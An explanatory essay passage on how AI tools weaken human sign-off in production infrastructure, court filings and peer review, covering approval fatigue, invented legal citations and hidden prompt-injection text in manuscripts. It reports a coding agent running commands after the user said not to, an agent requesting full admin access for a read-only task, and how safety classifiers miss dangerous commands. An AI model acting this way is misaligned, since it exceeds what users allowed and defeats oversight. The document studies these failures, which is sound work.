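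Judging by public accounts, narrower permissions or an enforced second approval would have prevented the outage whether a person or an AI proposed the deletion, and Amazon is right about that much. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made the same point to TechTarget, saying that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production at all. But "not AI" does not explain why excess permissions that had apparently done no harm when engineers used them caused trouble in December. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, and Amazon has an interest in protecting its product. Amazon's unpublished internal review of the outage would be better evidence than either account.

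A later episode shows that the assumption can fail even when a person types the command. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. According to Amazon, only one involved AI tools and none involved AWS (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer held the credential and intended the action, but relied on the agent's understanding of it. The Financial Times reported that an early version of an internal document, prepared for a meeting, listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting.

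### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 may be a related case, but too little is public to be sure. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October said that its initial investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. A fuller account followed on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that attackers posing as recruiters got an engineer to download malware in September. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they moved the money with stolen credentials. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which suggests that the attackers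 had tampered with the tool or taken it over. A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also considers the exchange's own AI tools part of the hack. These reports do not explain what the tool could do, whose permissions it used, or whether a conventional administration tool would have worked just as well for the attackers. Binance has hired a security company to review its findings.

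### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Amazon's defence relies partly on the fact that Kiro normally asks for approval before acting. Many coding agents do the same, showing the user each command and waiting for a click. The prompt is supposed to ensure that a person once again understands and intends each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough prompts, people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

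Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them.

An experiment gives better evidence because the right answer was known. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them what it measured. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

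Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a classifier that examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those it judges harmful. The published totals are enough to work out how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 of the more than one thousand dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped 943, six more, and about one in ten would still have got through.

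Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a change to its default setting, so the comparison deserves some caution. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in an artificial environment, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even if people guarding their own company's database caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half.

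Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent caused harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, but the difference is in the same direction.

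A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Distrust of AI does not seem to make people check more. According to TechTarget, a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project.

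### What this means for confirmation prompts

A click on "approve" is a form of sign-off, like a doctor's signature on a drafted note. Given these figures, it is poor evidence that anyone read the command. If Kiro did ask before deleting the environment in December, the engineer's approval would establish who was responsible, but not that the engineer had considered the consequences.

Asking users for approval less often should help, but not enough. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Changing what users are asked to judge may help more. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections must concern taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Railway has a similar feature, which collects changes to a project and displays them together before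 any take effect.

An approval step works only if software enforces it. Crane says a member of Cursor's staff acknowledged in December 2025 a critical bug in the mode meant to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves its plan. One user had typed an instruction not to run anything, but the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

In the experiment, the classifier's performance held steady however long the session lasted, but it still let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with its data if the reviewer sees a few such changes a week and has time to read them, as in peer review, but it makes little sense for someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

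Token scope and delayed deletion don't depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to set the scope, and agents now do some of that work. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the request. If the request had gone through, it would have created a credential much like the PocketOS token, which was made for a minor task but permitted everything.

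## Court filings with citations nobody had read

A lawyer's signature on a court filing carries more legal weight than a click on an approval prompt, but the people who rely on it make a similar assumption. The filing cites earlier cases that supposedly support its argument. The judge may not have time to look up every case, and relies on the lawyer to have found and read each one.

Some lawyers have no doubt always copied citations from a textbook or a colleague's brief without reading the cases. But somebody had once found each case in a law report, so the case at least existed. A language model can supply a citation to a case that does not exist.

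### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (as published by EDRM, an electronic-evidence organisation), anyone who signs, files or later argues from a paper in a US federal court certifies that existing law supports its legal claims, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The certification covers only what the person believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies both to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. It doesn't mention reading the cited cases, but it is hard to see how an inquiry could be reasonable without doing so.

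The courts' own intake procedures do not include looking up citations, so an unsigned brief will run into trouble sooner than a signed one full of invented cases. A judge must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly signs it, but Rule 5, also on EDRM's site, forbids the clerk to refuse a paper just because its form is wrong. The US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana treats a lawyer's electronic document as filed on the day it enters the system.

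English courts depend on lawyers in the same way. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court adopted another judge's remark that courts must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear".

### Why lawyers seldom invented cases

Before language models, anyone faking a convincing case had to make up the parties, court, date and a plausible reference number, then write facts and reasoning in a judge's style. Finding a genuine case took only a search in a library or database. The forger also had to give the other side a reference that would expose the fraud if they looked it up. A copying mistake could produce a wrong page number, but nobody could write a whole judgment by accident.

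The High Court knew of one English barrister who had gone to prison over a fake authority, in a case that led to disbarment in 2008. Others may have escaped notice, but a single known case is consistent with few lawyers having tried to pass off fake authorities. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language for the American Bar Association's magazine, recalls that a decade ago a bad citation suggested only carelessness.

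Language models make it easier to cite an invented case than a real one, because they can invent a case in seconds, while confirming a real one still means looking it up in a database. The details in a citation are therefore no longer evidence that somebody did some research.

Most lawyers first heard of the problem through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that Rule 11 gives lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

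### How many cases have come to light

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about content invented by AI, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such content, and discussed this more than in passing. It makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations.

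The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The cases come from the United States and dozens of other countries. In October, the software company Vaquill (2026) recorded 1,492 American cases out of 2,184, or 68%. The American share is high partly because American court records are easier to search.

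Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, found the same for the United States in 2025 and blamed the cost of lawyers, which leaves people to depend on free or cheap AI tools. No professional had read the cases these people cited. But lawyers account for hundreds of entries in the database too. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited the database's figure of 239 American cases by lawyers.

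Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". That is surely right relative to the number of documents that courts receive. But the database can include only fakes that somebody noticed and a court then discussed, so its total is a minimum.

British counts are smaller and use different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in the published judgments of England and Wales. In one, a barrister relied on an invented ruling in a £16 million dispute between oil companies. The count also includes cases that don't involve fake citations, such as a police officer's use of Copilot to write a victim's statement.

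### Ayinde: a law centre that relied on its barrister

In June 2025 the High Court gave one judgment on two cases that other judges had referred to it, both involving lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI without checking the results. In one, Frederick Ayinde had asked Haringey council in London for temporary housing while it reviewed a decision against him. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, took the council to court on his behalf and instructed a barrister who was still in training. The barrister wrote and signed the legal grounds, citing five cases that do not exist and describing the council's power to house someone during a review as a duty, although the word in the statute is "may".

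On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that the five cases could not be found. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times and received none. A month later the law centre took a reply the barrister had drafted, changed "me" and "I" to "we", and sent it to the council. The reply treated the fake cases as "cosmetic errors". A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

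The law centre told the High Court that it relied heavily on specialist barristers and had never routinely checked their citations. It had not occurred to its chief executive, or to the paralegal on the case, that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. The centre now checks every citation. The barrister claimed that nobody had checked any of their written work during the second half of their training, but their chambers disputed that supervision had been inadequate.

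Nobody established where the five cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools for research, then suggested that an internet search might have returned an AI summary that they had not recognised as one. The High Court concluded that the barrister had either faked the cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because of the barrister's inexperience and open questions about supervision, and referred the matter to the regulator. England's best-known judgment on AI citations therefore rests partly on a case in which AI use remains unproved, though the American spelling and formulaic prose the judges noticed suggest it.

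There is no such doubt in the other case. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He did legal research himself, using public AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor used that research in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or had nothing to do with the dispute. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

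The court relied on the solicitor, who relied on the client, who had complete confidence in the material. A barrister had also seen the papers and advised against the application. The solicitor's side said this barrister had not pointed out the fake citations, but the exact advice is in dispute.

Any of these people could have searched the National Archives' public website of judgments. Professional bodies had been warning lawyers since 2023 to check what AI tools produce, and the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not enough. The court told heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what they had done to make lawyers comply.

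### Two orders from judges' own offices

Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties but not to judges, who rely on their own staff and procedures for accuracy. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings containing AI-generated errors within three weeks of each other.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that the cited sources did not contain, quoted words that were not in the decisions it cited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the mistakes in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later listed the mistakes in a letter to Neals.

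In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of both the judge's office and the law school. The office had communicated its policy only by word of mouth. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but someone had entered an early draft on the public record by mistake.

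Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had no involvement. Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it. Here too, an early draft had gone onto the record without the usual review.

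Both judges blamed people for the failure, and Wingate called it "a lapse in human oversight". That is partly fair, since the normal review might well have caught the errors. But accidentally releasing an early draft was less dangerous when a person had written it. A clerk who quotes a document usually has it open, so even a rough draft is unlikely to contain statements that nobody made. A person's rough draft also tends to look unfinished, while one written with a model can read like a final opinion, so whoever files it has less reason to stop and check.

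Lawyers for the parties, who knew the record and had a client's interest at stake, found the errors in both rulings. But the CorMedix opinion stood for 23 days, during which someone unconnected to the case could have cited it in good faith. Neals gave that risk as a reason for removing it from public view.

Grassley complained that the replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. He was wrong on that point, and Neals answered by quoting a footnote in the replacement that says the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT.

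Neals has since put the ban on AI in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Wingate's rule looks like the stronger safeguard. The New Jersey intern had already ignored one ban, but staff can't print a nonexistent case, whether or not the drafter admits to using AI. However, the printouts would not have exposed the four uninvolved witnesses, because the declarations in a case are in its file, not in the law reports.

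### What a lookup can catch

Software can easily test whether a cited case exists. A program picks out each citation, searches for it in a database of judgments and reports any that are missing. This check is deterministic, but catching the other kinds of error takes more than that. The Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records.

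| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 18 of the 45 citations in Al-Haroun | Searching for the case |
| An invented case has a real case's number | "El Gendi v Camden" in Ayinde, whose number belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates | Comparing the name with the number |
| A real case does not contain the quoted words | The CorMedix opinion | Searching the judgment for those words |
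| A real case does not support the argument, or ended differently | The CorMedix opinion and many citations in Al-Haroun | Reading the case |

Ordinary code can handle the first three rows fairly well, though a decision missing from one database may still be genuine. The last row needs a reader who understands both the case and the argument. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass an automatic citation check, and that a skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

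This kind of error seems to be growing more prominent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Careful people make such errors too. The High Court's appendix to Ayinde describes the penalty in Mata as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and the firm, whereas Charlotin records a single $5,000 penalty owed jointly. A lookup would have missed this error because it would have confirmed only that Mata exists.

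Lawyers who learn of an error do not always go back to the source. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case decided on 13 November 2026. A lawyer who had been told that quotations in a brief did not exist filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The High Court summarises a Californian case from May 2025 in which lawyers removed two fakes the Californian court had noticed and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. In both cases the lawyers deleted only what the court had flagged, although its warning was evidence that nobody had read the cases.

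Specialised legal research tools draw on databases of real law, which should make invented cases rarer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33% of the time. The products and their underlying models have changed a great deal since then, so those results are out of date, and vendors' assurances are a poor substitute for new tests. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and then backtracked, at least implicitly.

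### Whether the responses have worked

Courts have mostly responded with penalties, which vary widely. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for several invented citations and evasive answers about them. The Delaware lawyer also had to pay $2,500. A New York court ordered a lawyer to pay $5,000 for 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the other side or the court had raised the problem, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. That lawyer had argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. New York's judges have avoided large fines for people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

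A fine can deter a lawyer who knows that citations need checking but skips the check to save time, but it does little to stop people who believe the citations are real. In a British tax appeal in 2023, a taxpayer named Harber presented nine invented decisions. When the tribunal questioned them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's own cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had supplied full copies and that anyone could read the judgments on public websites, which Harber had never heard of.

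Publicity has not stopped these filings either. Willison hoped in 2023 that the Mata story would keep other lawyers from making similar mistakes, and two years later called that hope naive. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem had grown despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges, and "shows no sign of abating".

Rules that require people to disclose AI use can help a court learn how a filing was written, but not whether anyone read the cases it cites. They also depend on people knowing and admitting that they used AI. The New Jersey intern did not disclose it, and the barrister in Ayinde denied using AI. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 recommends only that users consider whether to disclose, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

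Requiring copies of the cases is more promising. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach it. The copy has to come from a trustworthy database, because the lawyers in Mata produced fake copies on request. A court could instead look up the citations in every brief as it arrives and show the results to the judge and both sides. Like the address comparison that Instagram lacked, this check would work whether a person or a model wrote the text.

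The number of cases may have started to fall. Robert gives Charlotin's 2026 figures as 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better models and tools, not penalties.

Some of that decline is probably due to delay in adding cases. Subtracting the four figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so 1,406 date from before April. On 17 May the database held 1,455 cases, only 49 more. But the second quarter now has 435 cases, and at an even pace its first seven weeks would have produced about 225. The database was therefore probably missing around 175 cases in May that Charlotin added later, and a similar backlog now would account for much of the apparent fall. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern.

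British cases were still accumulating more than a year after the High Court's warning in Ayinde. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September. Eight weeks later, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100.

These totals do not prove that the warnings failed, because far more people now use AI for legal work. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of bad filings held steady while use grew, the risk per AI-assisted filing went down. To measure that risk, researchers would need to know how many filings involve AI and how many fake citations go unnoticed, and courts collect neither figure. Oliver Roberts has proposed that American courts report every AI-related sanction to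 their administrative office, which would at least replace one researcher's searches with a complete count of penalised lawyers and litigants.

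## Peer review when the referee uses a language model

Peer review, in which experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, relies largely on trust in the referees because their reports are hard to check. A judge can check a doubtful citation by looking up the case, but an editor who doubts a referee's report has to read the manuscript closely, which is the work the referee was supposed to do.

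Few referees are paid. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. The load is heaviest in computer science, where conferences review and publish full papers as journals do in other fields. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 ("LLM" stands for large language model). A referee with several long papers to review before a deadline has an obvious reason to give one to a chatbot.

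### What editors assume of a referee

Editors assume that a referee reads the manuscript as it appears on the page, judges it independently and keeps it confidential. Of these expectations, confidentiality has the clearest written rules. ICML, a large machine learning conference, forbids referees to discuss or share submissions without the organisers' approval. NeurIPS, another such conference, now forbids disclosure to anyone, "including any unsanctioned LLMs". Without those words, a referee might not think of uploading a file to a chatbot as disclosing it.

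Written rules cover only part of the independence that peer review relies on. ICML prohibits collusion, and Kim and colleagues found that recent AI policies at conferences and journals all emphasise independent judgement. But an editor asks several people to review a paper so that one can notice what another missed, and this works only if they don't all take advice from the same source. Before chatbots, no single adviser was available to most of the referees in a field.

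ICML now states that referees must read the whole body of a paper, though not its appendices. Nobody needed a rule requiring a person to read the paper, or to read the displayed page rather than the underlying file, when there was no other practical way to produce a review.

Rules on referees' use of AI now vary widely. Kim and colleagues report that CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned it in 2026, while *Nature* allows it for help with wording. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires referees to disclose any use and holds them responsible for the result.

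### Hidden text in manuscripts

In July 2025 the news organisation Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before review) on the website arXiv. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries. According to iAfrica, the institutions included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The authors had used white text or tiny type to ask for a favourable review.

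Ten days later *Nature* reported that it had independently found 18 such preprints. According to Smithsonian Magazine, their authors were affiliated with 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two sets may overlap, so adding them could count some papers twice.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that one author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while a Waseda professor defended hiding prompts in manuscripts as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans. The complaint about reviewers was fair, but the defence is weak. An author who wants to test whether a referee is using a chatbot needs only a harmless marker that would show up in the review. A hidden request for praise helps the author whenever it works, and the author then has no reason to expose the referee. Lin treats hiding such prompts as misconduct.

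It is unclear whether any author benefited. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that none of the papers Nikkei found had been through formal peer review. The versions sent to referees may also have differed from those online. Under its 2026 rules, ICML can reject a paper without review if it contains hidden instructions.

### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

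Hidden instructions can work only if referees give manuscripts to models, and many do. By November 2025 several researchers, including Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, had grown suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan the ICLR 2026 submissions for AI-generated text, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. The head of Pangram Labs, which sells a detector for such text, responded the next day.

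Pangram's detector sorts reviews into five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that it classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. To estimate the error rate, Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022. It wrongly classed about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, only about eight of the 2026 reviews would be wrongly classed as fully AI-generated.

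This check on old reviews cannot measure how often the detector mistakes a polished human review for a fully generated one, because few people could have asked a chatbot to polish a review in 2022. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently made that mistake. Pangram designed its newer model to separate the two, but the 21% may still include some referees who did their own thinking.

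ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's review, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. It did not punish anyone on that evidence alone, because a referee might have made sound judgements and used a model only to write them up. ICLR did not publish how many reviews both detectors flagged.

The fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, and the fully human ones 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi concludes that referees were delegating their judgement as well as their writing. That is plausible, but referees who rely on AI may already be more lenient, or may know less about the subjects of the papers they were assigned.

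### How ICML caught referees who had agreed not to use AI

ICML had two policies on referees' use of language models in 2026. The conservative one banned them at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive one let referees use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of the papers. The organisers assigned that policy only to referees who had chosen it or had said that either was acceptable.

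The organisers then marked each manuscript by drawing two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hiding an instruction in the PDF that told any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking a given pair was less than one in ten billion. When both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked that the referee had not just noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The organisers put the chance of any false match among all the reviews under the conservative policy at one in 10,000.

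The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 referees and removed those reviews. They also dropped 51 referees from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Under ICML's rules, a qualified author must be nominated from each submission to review other people's papers, and 398 of the 506 referees were serving in that role. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 referees, about 2% of all submissions. The announcement originally linked the rejected papers to all 506 referees, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

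Kim and colleagues give the same figures, but five of them also signed the announcement, so this is not independent confirmation. Semafor reported that ICML had caught about 2% of authors, but that figure is a share of papers. The organisers have published no figures for appeals or reversals. They wrote that some referees had contacted them to accept responsibility, but this does not show how many others disputed the finding.

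The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a referee who neglects the job or breaks the AI policy may have all their submissions rejected, whatever their merit. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews or the referees' intentions. The phrases showed that someone had given the paper to a model and used its output, but not whether that person had read the paper.

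ICML, the authors whom Nikkei exposed and the people who hid comments on GitHub all relied on the difference between raw and rendered text. ICML's phrases did not favour any verdict, however, and a person checked each match. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This result is some evidence that the authors' trick could also work, although a model may be more likely to insert an odd phrase than to change its assessment of a paper. Software that reads an image of each page instead of the text stored in the file would probably miss both kinds of instruction.

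### Three estimates of rule-breaking

ICML's marks caught only careless users, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and a referee could defeat it by rewording the model's output. Kim and colleagues also surveyed referees anonymously and ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews, with very different results.

| Evidence of AI use under the ban | Share | Main weakness |
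|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appeared | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews | Misses anyone who did not copy the model's text |
| Referees admitted it anonymously | 22.5% of 732 referees | Excludes people already caught, and depends on honesty |
| Pangram classed the review as mixed or AI-generated | About 48% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban | May count the effects of permitted spelling and grammar tools |

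Results under the permissive policy give an idea of how much model use the marks missed. Of the referees surveyed, 91.5% said they had used a model, but both phrases appeared in only 2.9% of reviews. Many had used it only to understand the paper, which would leave no trace in the review.

The survey is probably the best guide of the three, and it suggests that at least a fifth of referees broke a rule they had accepted. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Referees blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what the policy prohibited.

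### What AI feedback did to reviews at ICLR 2025

A ban also gives up possible benefits. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 test of a tool that commented on reviews instead of writing them. The tool looked for vague criticisms, questions the submitted paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a referee submitted a review, it sent private suggestions that the referee was free to ignore. It did not propose new criticisms or see the referee's scores.

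The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected added an average of 14 words to a review. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time.

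The 89% figure covers only reviews whose referees had accepted most of the suggestions, so it does not measure the average benefit of offering feedback. Length may also have influenced the comparison. In an earlier experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding information. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tool probably made some reviews clearer, but the trial did not test whether it helped referees find more errors.

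Kim and colleagues ran a second large trial at ICML 2026, comparing the two policies. They took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted the permissive policy and randomly moved a tenth to the conservative one. The acceptance rate was 26.5% under the permissive policy and 27.0% under the conservative one, and average scores were 3.32 and 3.31 out of 6. Permissive-policy reviews were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a five-point range. Adjusting for length halved that gain.

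This trial tested a policy on AI use rather than AI use itself. Judging by Pangram's sample, switching policies changed the share of reviews with AI involvement by only about 22 percentage points, because so many referees ignored the ban. Any effect of AI involvement on scores could therefore be four or five times as large as the policy's effect. The published figures allow for a policy effect of up to about 0.05 points, so AI involvement might raise a score by roughly a quarter of a point at most. This rough calculation assumes that the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviews involved AI.

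### Good reviews that share the same mistakes

The evidence on whether models can review well is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they tried. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. Human reviewers may do no better. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in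 which only one of 79 reviews identified a planted flaw.

Editors face a more important issue when several reviews come from models. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared panels of up to eight models from different developers with the human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. A single model's scores agreed with those of human referees about as well as another human's did. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 people, and it missed between a third and a half of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human referees.

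By a standard formula, if the errors of *n* equally accurate referees have an average correlation of ρ, their combined score is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight referees are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independence and improved the scores.

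The same problem could arise in an ordinary panel when human referees consult models. ChatGPT accounted for 53% of the tools that ICML's referees named. An editor with four signed reviews may have fewer than four independent opinions, and could not tell this from the reviews. Mueller tested panels made up only of models, so we don't yet know how far this happens when people read the paper and then consult a model.

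### What survives when referees may use AI openly

A referee who still reads the paper sees the manuscript as displayed and can notice when a model's summary doesn't match it. But the model may receive hidden text. Thakkar and colleagues' tool extracted the text stored in each PDF, which would normally include white text. A conference that supplies its own tool can instead give the model only what appears on the page.

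A referee's independence depends on when they consult the model. In the ICLR trial, the tool commented on how clearly referees had expressed opinions they had already submitted. Asking the model for a paper's weaknesses before reading the paper is riskier. One ICML referee admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and disclosing that influence would not undo it.

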